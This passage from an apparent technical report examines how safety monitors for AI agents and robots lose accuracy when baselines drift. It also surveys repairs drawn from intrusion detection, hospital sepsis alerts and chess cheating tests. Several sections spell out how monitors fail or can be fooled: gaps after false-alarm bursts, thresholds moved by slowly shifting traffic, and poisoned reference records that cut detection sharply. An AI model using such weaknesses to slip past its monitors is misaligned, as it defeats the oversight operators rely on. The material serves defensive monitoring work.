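With 199 benign records, the threshold starts at the 180th-smallest score. One false alarm raises it to the 184th, while one benign case without an alarm leaves it unchanged. Each false alarm lowers the rate used to set the threshold by 0.018, and nine benign cases without an alarm bring it back up. The rate therefore settles only when one benign case in ten raises an alarm.

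Adding up the updates gives the total number of false alarms in $T$ benign cases:

$$aT + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{g}.$$

The working rate can't fall much below zero, because a monitor with a negative rate raises no alarms, and the rate then rises again. In this example, the monitor therefore never exceeds the target by more than about six false alarms, however the scores change.

This guarantee does not cover detection. Six false alarms in a row push the rate below zero and switch the monitor off until seven benign cases have passed. An attack in that interval would raise no alarm. A larger step size responds faster to a change but makes such gaps more likely, since with $g$ at 0.1 a single false alarm cuts the rate from 0.10 to 0.01. An operator can limit the damage by capping the threshold, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

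In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) tested the method on a system that limits what agents spend. Before each call to a language model, the system forecasts an upper bound on how many tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) the answer will use. It blocks the call if the bound exceeds the remaining budget. The actual number was meant to stay within the bound 90% of the time.

The shift test used stored ChatGPT conversations instead of agent runs. Besanson calibrated the bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The fixed bound covered 98.8% of the answers, so it was too high and would have blocked calls that fit within the budget. An adaptive bound with a step size of 0.02 brought coverage back to 90.0%. A safety monitor with the same drift would flag 1.2% of benign cases instead of 10%, and would probably miss more attacks.

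The adaptive result is less impressive than it looks because, with the 29,314 answers in the test, the formula alone keeps average coverage within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. The test confirms that the rule works as its arithmetic requires, but the bounds can still be poor for some kinds of conversation even when coverage averages 90%.

### When nobody checks the cases without alarms

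The spending system receives the true token count after every call, so it can always check whether its bound was right. A safety monitor seldom gets such complete feedback, because people usually review only the cases that raised an alarm.

This matters little for the false-positive rate while attacks are rare. The operator finds every false alarm during the reviews and can treat all episodes without an alarm as benign. In the earlier example with 10,000 episodes, 100 of them harmful, the monitor missed 25 attacks. Counting these 25 as benign hardly changes the updates, because more than 9,800 benign episodes also raised no alarm.

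The same shortcut also prevents the update from controlling missed attacks. Suppose the operator will accept missing 25% of attacks and applies the update to harmful cases, with $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 for a miss. If people review only alarms, they find only attacks that the monitor caught, so $\text{err}_t$ is always 0. With $g$ at 0.02, each caught attack raises the permitted miss rate by 0.5 percentage points, and nothing lowers it. After 150 caught attacks the rate reaches 100% and the monitor stops raising alarms, which happens sooner if the monitor catches more attacks at first.

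To avoid this, the operator has to review a random sample of the episodes without alarms. If the sample is 2%, each missed attack found counts as 50. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the example, 2% of the 9,826 episodes without alarms is about 197, which would contain half a missed attack on average. Finding ten would take nearly 4,000 reviews. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold probably finds more attacks per review, though attacks that score very low will remain hard to find. The estimate stays right on average as long as the operator records each episode's chance of selection and weights it accordingly.

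Stopping the agent can also leave the operator without outcomes for the cases that raised alarms, so false alarms can't be counted either. If a monitor stops a robot because it predicts the robot will drop a cup, nobody learns whether the cup would have fallen. Some cases can still be checked. For example, an analyst may be able to tell from the log that a halted payment was going to an attacker. Updating the threshold continuously adds another risk, because an attacker could move it by changing the traffic slowly.

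### Refitting the last layer from outcomes

A changed task can make both a monitor's ranking of cases and its threshold unreliable. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems with separate repairs. Its monitor predicts failures of robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor relies on someone reporting after every episode whether the robot succeeded.

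The monitor is a small neural network that reads the robot model's internal activations. After each episode, the method leaves the network's earlier layers alone and refits only the last one, a list of 130 weights $\theta$. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{k} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k} \sum_{c \in k} (y_k - \theta \cdot z_c)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2,$$

plus a tiny penalty on large weights. The first part compares the prediction at each moment $c$ of episode $k$ with the outcome $y_k$, which is 1 for a failure. Dividing by the number of moments $n_k$ stops long episodes from dominating, and $\rho$, set at 0.999, slowly reduces the influence of old ones. The second part pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$, so a few unlucky episodes can't overturn what the monitor learned before deployment.

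The alarm threshold $\tau$ changes only after successful episodes:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,(\text{false alarm} - 0.10),$$

where "false alarm" is 1 or 0. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without one lowers it by 0.005. This is adaptive conformal inference applied directly to the threshold. After 1,000 successes, the false-positive rate is within about two percentage points of its 10% target, even though the score itself keeps changing.

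Leaving failures out of this update was essential. When Jadhav and colleagues updated after every episode in one set of tasks, each correct alarm on a failure also raised the threshold. The monitor then flagged only 29% of failures by the end of the episode, compared with 94% when they updated only after successes, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.5%.

They tested the method on simulated robots while changing the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the robot, without signalling the change to the monitor. The table gives AUROC for separating failures from successes on the same task, over episodes 21 to 60 after each change. One alternative reset the monitor using recent episodes whenever a drift test raised an alert.

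| Simulated test | Unchanged monitor | Reset after detected drift | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Wider range of disturbances | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Earlier tasks, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Earlier tasks, another robot model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |

Refitting helped in four of the five tests, though by no more than 0.05. In all five, resetting was worse than leaving the monitor alone, so operators who discard the old baseline as soon as conditions change risk making the monitor worse. A reset replaces hundreds of partly relevant episodes with a few recent ones.

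The refitted monitors kept their overall false-positive rates between 8.2% and 8.9%, but the rates rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The long-run guarantee allows this because it limits only the average over all successes, not the rate under any particular condition.

On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, the average AUROC after a switch of task or model version was 0.536 for the unchanged monitor and 0.656 for the refitted one. A monitor reset at exactly the right moment reached 0.613. Refitting gave no advantage in the first ten runs after a switch. Most switches changed the robot's model along with its task, so these results don't show the effect of changing the task alone. Five calibration runs were also too few to set a 10% threshold, and the study doesn't report a false-positive rate for the real arms.

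On the first real task, before any switch, the constantly refitted monitor did worse than the unchanged one, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.62. Even the improved figure of 0.656 is too low for a monitor that has to detect most failures with few false alarms. All the main results also come from runs that no alarm interrupted, so every outcome was available. A monitor that could stop the robot would have fewer outcomes to learn from.

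### CheckVLA: predicting what the robot should see

Designers can also choose a score that depends less on the surroundings. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that commit to a sequence of movements and carry it out without checking the cameras again. If a cup slips halfway through, such a robot goes on as if it were still holding it. The monitor uses a separate model to predict what the cameras should show after each planned movement, and compares the prediction with the actual images.

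Because the prediction takes the robot's movements into account, a large change in the image isn't suspicious if the robot has just turned around. This resembles a baseline conditioned on a partner's moves, except that the condition is the robot's own plan. A second network combines recent prediction errors into a risk score. Its training data include harmless deviations labelled as normal, so it learns not to treat every deviation as a failure.

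Liu and colleagues set a conformal threshold on the highest standardised risk in each successful episode. This limits the chance that the monitor intervenes needlessly at any point in such an episode. In simulated kitchens, with that limit set at 5%, the monitor detected 77.9% of failures in time. A version that ignored the robot's movements detected 48.6%, and one that received shuffled movements detected 37.9%.

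When the risk score exceeds the threshold, the robot replans its remaining movements. The complete system finished 36.1% of tasks, compared with 27.6% for a robot that replanned at regular intervals and used the robot model about as often. Better timing accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gain. The rest came from adjusting how much of the old plan to keep and from a memory of completed steps, so the success rate doesn't measure the monitor alone.

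The limit on needless interventions covers only the first one in an episode, and it may no longer hold in a new kitchen or with a new camera. The operator then needs successful episodes from the new surroundings, and can collect them by running the monitor in *shadow mode*, where it scores the robot but doesn't intervene. The robot finishes or fails each task, so the operator learns the outcomes of episodes that an active monitor would have interrupted.

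## How intrusion detection, hospitals and chess handle outdated baselines

Network defenders, hospitals and chess officials dealt with outdated baselines before anyone had to monitor AI agents. A network defender compares today's records with records known to be harmless. A hospital's software compares a patient's data with patterns from earlier patients, and a chess official compares a player's moves with those expected at the player's rating. Each field has its own fixes for outdated baselines, some of which depend on conditions that seldom hold for AI agents.

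### Intrusion detection: from regular retraining to OWAD

An anomaly-based intrusion detector learns from a network's normal records and flags whatever differs from them. A software patch, a new device or a change in how people use the system can make harmless records look strange. Defenders have often retrained the detector at regular intervals, but this takes a lot of labelling, and they still have to decide how long the intervals should be. Others have watched for a rise in the detector's error rate, which they can see only after the detector has made the errors and someone has labelled the records.

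*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods and its own, OWAD. It says that tools such as Transcend and CADE pick out individual records that don't fit the old data, but don't show how normal behaviour has changed as a whole. Another method, Unlearn, updates the detector while protecting the parameters that mattered for old data, but it also protects what the detector learned from records that are no longer normal.

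OWAD first converts each score into a rank. If 80% of the known normal records score lower than a given record, its calibrated score is 0.8. Raw scores often cluster between 0.9 and 1. Calibration spreads the old records' scores evenly from 0 to 1, so a cluster among the new records is easy to detect.

To test for a shift, OWAD sorts the old and new calibrated scores into bins and measures the difference between the two histograms with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

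$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of records in bin $i$. It then mixes all the scores, deals them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. If that happens less than 5% of the time, OWAD reports a shift.

OWAD's explanation step reduces labelling by searching for a set of records that reproduces the new histogram with as many old records and as few new ones as possible. People have already checked the old records, so they only have to label the chosen new ones and remove any attacks. If the purchasing agent now looks up prices twice on half of its orders, OWAD would ideally keep the old single-lookup orders and ask an analyst about a few double-lookup ones. The old records it drops show which behaviour is no longer normal.

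Finally, OWAD retrains the detector on the chosen records by minimising

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + \lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{new}} - \theta_i)^2.$$

$L$ is the detector's ordinary training loss, $\theta_i$ is one of its parameters before the update, and $\Omega_i$ measures how much that parameter matters for the old records that are still normal. The penalty keeps important parameters near their old values. Old records that OWAD dropped contribute little to $\Omega_i$, so the penalty does little to preserve what the detector learned from them.

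### Fewer false alarms on a power grid

Han and colleagues tried OWAD on the control system of a large Chinese electricity company. The detector monitored the logs of more than 20 devices for 18 weeks, and analysts labelled its alarms. The table shows false alarms on three of the devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update, as OWAD found no shift |
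| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The number of users on device B and their use of file transfers had changed dramatically. On device C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services started. Labelling took little effort, as an operator could label about 200 log entries for one device in half an hour.

On Device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold by week 18, but the shift test gave a p-value of 0.257 and detected no shift. The test missed this rise because it compares whole histograms, while false alarms come from the small share of records beyond the threshold. An operator should therefore also count alarms on known benign records, as Shire and Kim did with activation probes.

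The trial measured only false alarms, because nobody knew which attacks, if any, the logs contained. In a separate test on labelled supercomputer logs, each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new records.

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retraining on old and new records | 2,238 | 233 |
| Unlearn | 3,350 | 105 |
| Transcendent, the successor to Transcend | 1,508 | 552 |
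| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 |

Transcendent and OWAD reduced false alarms by almost the same amount, but Transcendent missed more than four times as many anomalies. An operator who counted only false alarms would have judged the two equally good.

### Cloud changes and updates that backfire

*CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared how different changes affect eight detectors for cloud systems. The detectors read system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. All eight learned from a cloud running the website software WordPress 6.2. The researchers then switched to another application, another version of WordPress, or another container runtime, the software that starts cloud applications and isolates them from each other.

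The table gives F1 scores averaged over the eight detectors, and the scores of the detector that did best before any change, a variational autoencoder. This model compresses and reconstructs each record, then flags those it reconstructs badly.

| Change | Average F1 | F1 of the variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| WordPress 5.6 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| WordPress 4.8 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
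| Application Jinja2 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Application Joomla | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Runtime component gVisor | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Runtime component cri-o | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Changing the runtime hurt detection the most, although the application and its users' actions stayed the same. One component of the runtime wraps system calls for security, and the other generates many system calls of its own. The new runtime was harmless, but it shifted the share of a single type of system call by as much as 30%, while the largest such difference between attack and normal records was 4.67%. For an AI agent, the closest counterpart is probably a new framework for running its tool calls, which can change every log entry without changing any of the agent's decisions.

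With gVisor, the variational autoencoder still caught 99.95% of attacks, but its precision was 0.50, about the same result as flagging every record in a test where half were attacks. Its AUROC had fallen from 0.998 to 0.738, so a new threshold alone could not have restored its earlier performance. A plain autoencoder had a lower F1 score, 0.61, but its AUROC was still 0.880, so a new threshold might have recovered much of its performance.

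Yu and colleagues then retrained both autoencoders on labelled data from the changed systems. The table shows F1 scores after retraining on randomly chosen data.

| Share of new data used | Plain, Jinja2 | Plain, gVisor | Variational, Jinja2 | Variational, gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

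Retraining on 10% of the data restored the variational autoencoder's performance on the new runtime but badly damaged it on the new application, where it had been working well. When the researchers chose the 10% differently, its F1 on Jinja2 fell from 0.934 to 0.573. Retraining on 30% or more improved its performance under all six changes, however they chose the data.

The plain autoencoder, however, got worse on both new applications after every retraining, whatever the method or amount of data. The paper's statement that retrained models were always the best is therefore wrong for these two cases. Yu and colleagues suspect that the plain autoencoder overfits the new data.

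These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried various settings and reported the best result for each scenario. An operator can't pick settings that way for a change that has just happened. It is safer to keep the old detector, test both versions on labelled cases from the changed system, and switch only if the new one does better.

### Detectors that label their own data

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a process much like OWAD's but without the human labelling. The detector starts with records labelled as normal or as attacks and measures how similar each one is to the average normal record. It then fits one bell curve to the similarities of the normal records and another to those of the attacks. Each new record gets the label of the curve that makes its similarity more likely. The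 detector then retrains on those labels, with a penalty for changing the similarity it computes between any two records.

The researchers report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. One of their tests moved from network data collected in 2017 to data from 2019, which contained very few normal records. They generated more by interpolating between real ones, and 98% of the normal records in the balanced 2019 set are synthetic. They seem to have done this before splitting the set into training and test data. If so, synthetic records made from the same originals could appear in both, which would make the test too easy.

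Another risk is that the detector trains on its own labels, including the wrong ones. In the earlier made-up example, normal scores are centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves cross at 1.5, and the detector labels anything above that as harmful. If an update raises all normal scores by 2, the detector labels 69% of normal records as attacks and trains itself to keep flagging them. If instead a new kind of attack has scores centred on 1, the detector labels 69% of those attacks as normal and learns to let them through.

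Self-labelling therefore works best after small changes, when the old detector is still mostly right. An adversary such as the imposter in the GAMBIT chess benchmark, which learned to imitate honest messages, could also exploit it, because every imitation the detector accepts becomes another example of normal behaviour. A person who checks even a small random sample of the labels might notice either problem.

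### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use software to warn staff of it early. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts the alerts from one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The total number of alerts per day rose by 43% from the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after (Jercich, *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*), while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35% (EHRIntelligence).

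If both figures cover the same weeks, the number of alerts per patient rose by a factor of

$$\frac{1.43}{0.65} = 2.2.$$

Part of that increase may have come from healthier patients staying away. If none of the missing 35% would have caused an alert, their absence alone would raise alerts per patient by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. But it would not raise the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%, so some of the remaining patients must have scored higher than the hospitals' usual patients.

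The counts don't show whether those higher scores were wrong. The researchers suggested that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so a model that worked perfectly might also have raised more alerts. Similarly, a rise in an agent monitor's alarms could mean that the monitor has become less accurate or that there are more real problems to detect.

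The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses reported too many, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model linked to alert fatigue*. A pause ends the overload, but it also removes whatever protection the alerts gave. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, says hospitals need a way to anticipate and handle high alert volumes. For example, a hospital could decide in advance to show alerts only for the highest-scoring patients when staff are short.

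### Alerts that change their own outcomes

Many clinical models estimate each patient's risk of an illness or complication. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the illness or complication. *Calibration drift* is the gradual loss of this match as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. The model may still rank patients correctly by risk even when its probabilities have become wrong.

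Suppose that patients with a stated risk of 10% now deteriorate only 5% of the time. The simplest repair subtracts a constant from every patient's log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.75.$$

A patient with a stated risk of 30% then gets a corrected risk of 17%. Like a new threshold for a probe, this correction keeps the ranking of patients the same, and it requires only enough recent outcomes to estimate one number.

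The repair goes wrong if the alerts caused the improvement. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 100 who deteriorate. Staff treat every flagged patient and prevent 100 of the 300 cases.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Apparent precision | 30% | 20% |
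| Apparent detection rate | 75% | 67% |

The model looks less accurate because its alerts led to early treatment that prevented some patients from deteriorating, and a better treatment would make the apparent error larger. Recalibrating the model on these outcomes would lower the stated risk for the flagged group from 30% to 20%. With an alert threshold of 25%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts, the early treatment would stop, and the number who deteriorate would return to 300.

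One remedy is to judge an alert by the patient's condition at the time of the alert, for instance using test results from before treatment. Another is to run the model in shadow mode for a while, with its alerts hidden from clinicians. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would give the clearest answer but is hard to justify if the alerts save lives.

An agent monitor changes outcomes in the same way when it halts a payment. No money is lost, so an analyst who labels logged episodes by their results would count the successful alarm as a false one. The label should depend on what the agent was about to do.

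### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical software also has to satisfy regulators, who once had to review each significant change separately. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

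For a sepsis model, a plan might allow the maker to recalculate the probabilities with recent patients, provided the new version passes a fixed test. It would probably not cover a type of input that nobody had thought of. The plan mainly helps calibration by requiring the maker to choose the test data and the pass mark before seeing the results. This matters because, after a flood of false alarms, people are under pressure to accept any threshold that stops the alarms.

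### Chess ratings that stood still

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tests chess players for cheating by comparing their moves with those expected at their rating. His model uses chess programs to judge each legal move and estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose it. If someone plays far better than expected for their rating, they may have had help from a computer.

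Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a club player might have 1600 and a master 2200. A rating gap of $\Delta$ points gives the stronger player an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives about 75%, as the slides for *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* note.

Chess ratings change only after official games, and the pandemic stopped most of those. In *Pandemic Lag* (2021), Regan explains that young players kept improving while their official ratings stayed the same for 15 months. Using those ratings would have biased his tests for cheating towards false positives.

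Regan's figures give a rough idea of the size of this bias. He measures quality of play on the rating scale, and the average for ten players in one tournament has a standard error of about 40 points. For a single player, the standard error would be roughly 126 points. Suppose an official investigates anyone who plays at least 294 points above their rating, which an honest player with a correct rating would do 1% of the time. If an honest player's rating is 199 points too low, the chance rises to 23%.

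A rating can also be too high if the player has declined since it was set. With a correct rating, this test would have about a 52% chance of catching a cheat whose computer adds 300 points. If the rating is 100 points too high, the chance falls to 23%. In monitoring terms, an outdated rating makes the test fail closed for improving players and fail open for declining ones.

### Correcting the ratings

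Regan's correction uses the time since April 2020 and a few facts about the player. For most young players, it adds

$$15 \times m \times \frac{3000 - R}{1000} \times \sqrt{\frac{K}{40}}$$

points, where $m$ is the number of months and $R$ is the official rating. The fraction applies only above a rating of 2000. $K$ determines how far a single result moves a rating and is usually 40 for young players. For children born in 2008 or later, Regan replaced the 15 with 25.

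Annie Wang, who won the US Junior Women's Championship in July 2021, had an official rating of 2384 and a $K$ of 20. After 15 months, the formula gives 15 × 15 × 0.616 × 0.707, or 98 points, so Regan judged her play against a rating of 2482.

He then compared the corrected ratings with the quality of play in three championships with ten players each.

| Championship | Official average | Corrected average | Measured play |
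|---|---|---|---|
| Junior women | 2101 | 2300 | 2337 |
| Junior men or mixed | 2492 | 2550 | 2527 |
| Seniors | 2494 | no correction | 2459 |

The averages for measured play have a margin of error of about 80 points, so only the junior women's result is clear. They played 236 points above their official ratings but only 37 above the corrected ones. If a player's rating were still 37 points too low after the correction, the chance of a false accusation in the example would be about 2% instead of 23%.

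This is a fair test, because Regan had fixed the formula before these games. The formula also doesn't use the suspect's own moves to set the baseline. If he had raised each player's rating to match their recent play, cheaters could have raised their own baselines by cheating.

Cheats could still distort the formula through the data used to fit it. Regan estimates that cheating was 100 to 200 times as common online as in person. He first noticed the problem of outdated ratings at a European youth championship played online in September 2020. Among the 689 players, he found four clear cases of cheating and thought at least four of another five were probably cheating, though he wasn't sure of any one of them. After he removed the high outliers, players in three of the younger sections still played 83 to 235 points above expectation on average, while the other sections came close to it. He took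 this as evidence that the ratings were out of date and the model was sound.

Deciding how many outliers to remove took judgement. If cheats remain in the data, the correction will be too large and will make later cheats harder to catch. If too many strong players are removed, it will be too small, and honest children who have improved quickly will come under suspicion.

A correction that works for a whole tournament can still be wrong for one player. In August 2023, Velpula Sarayu of India had an official rating of 1845, and some people were suspicious of how well she played. Regan's formula put her at 2398 (*Should These Quantities Be Linear*, 2023). A player of that strength is expected to score 96% against one rated 1845. Regan conceded that 2398 might be too high for her but said the formula was still accurate across the entire fields of similar tournaments. That accuracy supports the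 baseline for the field but is weaker evidence about her. In actual cheating cases, Regan estimates the player's strength individually.

Regan says in *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024) that he hadn't realised how distorted ratings below 2000 already were before the pandemic. They had become too spread out, so they overstated the differences between players. Jeff Sonas, who analysed the problem, proposed squeezing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000. If the squeeze were even, a gap of 200 points would become 120, and the stronger player's expected score would fall from 76% to 67%. A correction fitted while two faults are present may partly compensate for both, and it becomes wrong when someone repairs only one of them.

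The International Chess Federation has corrected ratings in bulk before. In 1986 it added 100 points to the rating of every active woman except Susan Polgar, who had played so many men that her rating was already accurate. The pandemic ratings would eventually have become accurate without a bulk correction, but Regan expected that to take years, and cheating tests are often needed within a day. He therefore kept a separate baseline for his tests while the official ratings did not change.

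### Which repairs carry over to AI agents

Regan's approach suits an operator who knows what has changed and how much that change usually moves the scores. If every past update of an agent's framework has added two tool calls per order, the operator can allow for two more after the next update, without using live episodes that might contain attacks. Few agents have such a regular history. Young chess players mostly improve gradually, whereas a model update can suddenly move scores in either direction. Regan could also check his correction against chess programs, whose rating of a move doesn't depend on who played it. Most agent tasks have no comparable independent check, so the operator has to test the allowance on fresh benign episodes.

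OWAD's way of choosing records for review should work for monitors that read tool calls, provided that some old episodes are still normal and an analyst can recognise an attack in the new ones. It is less useful for an activation probe after a model update, because all the stored activations come from the old model. Checks also need to be more frequent for agents. Han and colleagues checked for shifts every nine weeks because the power grid's systems were relatively stable, but an agent would go through several unannounced updates in that time.

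The purchasing firm can apply hospitals' experience with alert volumes almost unchanged. It can count alarms per order as well as per week, and decide in advance which ones its analysts will read when there are too many. Recalibrating on outcomes is harder for the firm, because a hospital eventually learns what happened to most of its patients, even if treatment has altered the result, while the firm may never learn whether an order that raised no alarm went to a fraudulent supplier unless someone checks it.

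Self-labelling takes the least labour, but it is also the method an agent's operator has least reason to trust, because it requires the old monitor to be right about most new episodes. After a large change, the operator doesn't know whether it is. Self-labelling could still help to sort episodes for human review, where a wrong label wastes some of an analyst's time but doesn't become part of the baseline.

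## Checking and approving a new baseline

Any recalibration can record harmful behaviour as normal, even if people choose the data rather than letting the old monitor label it. Suppose an attacker has been diverting some of the purchasing agent's payments for three weeks without anyone noticing. If the operator uses records from those weeks as the new benign baseline, the monitor will treat the diverted payments as normal. It will also raise fewer alarms, so the recalibration will seem to have worked.

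If the operator sets the threshold using harmful records, their high scores push it up, and the monitor misses other attacks with similar scores. If the operator also trains the monitor on these records, it may learn to give such episodes low scores, in which case lowering the threshold again won't help much.

### How a few records move the threshold

With 1,000 benign records and a 1% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The exact scores of the 990 records below it don't affect the threshold, which makes it imprecise even when every record is benign. Shire and Kim calculate that the resulting false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, nearly a third of the target. Two operators who each collect 1,000 benign records could easily end up with true rates of 0.7% and 1.3%.

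Harmful records in the reference data add an upward bias to this noise. In the made-up example, a threshold of 2.326 detects 75% of attacks. If ten of the 1,000 reference records are ordinary attacks mislabeled as benign orders, the threshold rises to about 2.67 and detection falls to 63%. With 50 such records, detection falls to about 20%. The rule allows no more than about ten reference records above the threshold, so about 40 or more of the 50 attacks must lie at or below it.

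The false-positive rate gives no warning of this. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that with $n_0$ benign and $n_1$ harmful reference records and a target of $a$,

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le a - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1 - a - F),$$

where $F$ is the average share of the harmful records that score at or below the threshold. In the example with ten attacks, $F$ is about 0.37 and the bound is 0.38%, well below the 1% target. The operator gets fewer false alarms than planned and has little reason to look further. The bound exceeds the target only if $F$ is above $1-a$, which would mean that the harmful records tend to score lower than the benign ones. On nine real datasets, Bashari and colleagues consistently found that contamination made detectors too cautious about raising alarms.

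Deliberate contamination is far more damaging than a few random mistakes. Shire and Kim ran nine tests in which they reset a threshold using 1,000 stored prompts. When the set was clean, the probes detected 35% to 72% of harmful prompts. When the researchers contaminated 1% of the set, the probes detected only 0.6% to 1.7%. Contaminating 0.5% cut detection by at least ten percentage points in four of the nine tests.

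Shire and Kim used only sets of 1,000 records. A larger set helps if the number of bad records stays the same. In the made-up example, ten bad records among 5,000 would reduce detection only from 75% to about 72%, however high they scored. A larger set doesn't help if bad records still make up 1% of it.

### When the threshold comes from live traffic

An operator who has no clean reference set may set the threshold so that the monitor keeps flagging the same share of live traffic as before. This works only if the share of attacks is also the same. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of all cases and a share $\pi$ of them are harmful, then

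$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{f}{\pi},$$

because the monitor can't catch more attacks than it flags. In the earlier example, where the monitor kept flagging 1.74% of traffic while attacks rose from 1% to 5%, even a perfect score could have detected at most 35% of them.

In Shire and Kim's tests, the same rise left detection at 20% to 32% and cut the false-positive rate to between 12% and 31% of its target. When a quarter of the traffic was harmful, the probes detected only 4% to 7% of attacks. The repair therefore weakens the monitor most when attacks are most common. If attacks stop altogether, the repair errs in the other direction, because a monitor that keeps flagging 1.74% of traffic then has a false-positive rate of 1.74%.

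A small labelled sample can reveal whether attacks have become more common. In a random sample of 300 cases, an analyst would expect to find 3 attacks if attacks make up 1% of all cases and 15 if they make up 5%. The operator can also remove the attacks from the labelled sample and keep the rest for a proper reference set.

Outsiders can also add to live traffic by sending the agent messages. When Shire and Kim contaminated 2% of the traffic used for this repair, the probes detected less than 2% of harmful prompts.

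### Protecting the reference set

The obvious protection is to limit who can change the reference set. The agent and the people who run it day to day should be able to add to the raw logs, but not edit them or decide which episodes become benign records. Each record should show where it came from, who labelled it and when it entered the set. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for managing AI agents at financial firms, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) recommend an append-only log that reveals tampering and that the firm's risk managers can read without going through the business unit that uses the agent. They also recommend comparing a fingerprint of the agent's current prompt with the approved one at each use, so that nobody can change the prompt unnoticed while the baseline stays the same.

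Such a log shows whether someone altered a record after it was written, but not whether the recorded activity was benign, because the log can accurately record a hijacked order. People therefore have to read some of the records, and which ones they choose matters a great deal.

Narayanan and Nagaraj require 500 test runs for the baseline of a high-risk agent and want people to check at least 10% of them. If five of the 500 runs are harmful and reviewers pick 50 at random, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one. Bashari and colleagues instead have reviewers label the highest-scoring records and delete only those that turn out to be harmful. In the made-up set of 1,000 records with ten attacks, the 50 highest scores would include about nine of the attacks, and removing those nine would return detection to nearly 75%.

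Deleting all 50 without reading them would also remove about 41 legitimate orders, and the new threshold would then flag about 5% of benign cases, five times the target. Bashari and colleagues saw the same kind of error when they tried deletion without review on real data.

Their method depends on the score ranking most harmful records near the top. Reviewers will miss an attack that scores low. Such an attack has little effect on the threshold, but it can distort a score trained on the same records. If the records will train the score, reviewers should read a random sample as well as the top scores. When a reference set grows over time, they can concentrate on the highest-scoring additions, since earlier reviewers have already read the older records.

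The operator should also keep the *original reference set*, unchanged, beside the current one. Suppose each weekly update raises the threshold by 0.05. After 26 weeks, the threshold has risen from 2.326 to 3.626 and detection has fallen from 75% to 27%. Each comparison with the previous week's baseline would show only a small change, but the share of records in the original set that raise an alarm would have fallen from one in 100 to about one in 7,000.

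A gap between the two sets isn't proof of harm, because honest work changes too. The original set gets less useful as the firm's suppliers, tools and products change, so the operator eventually has to approve a new one.

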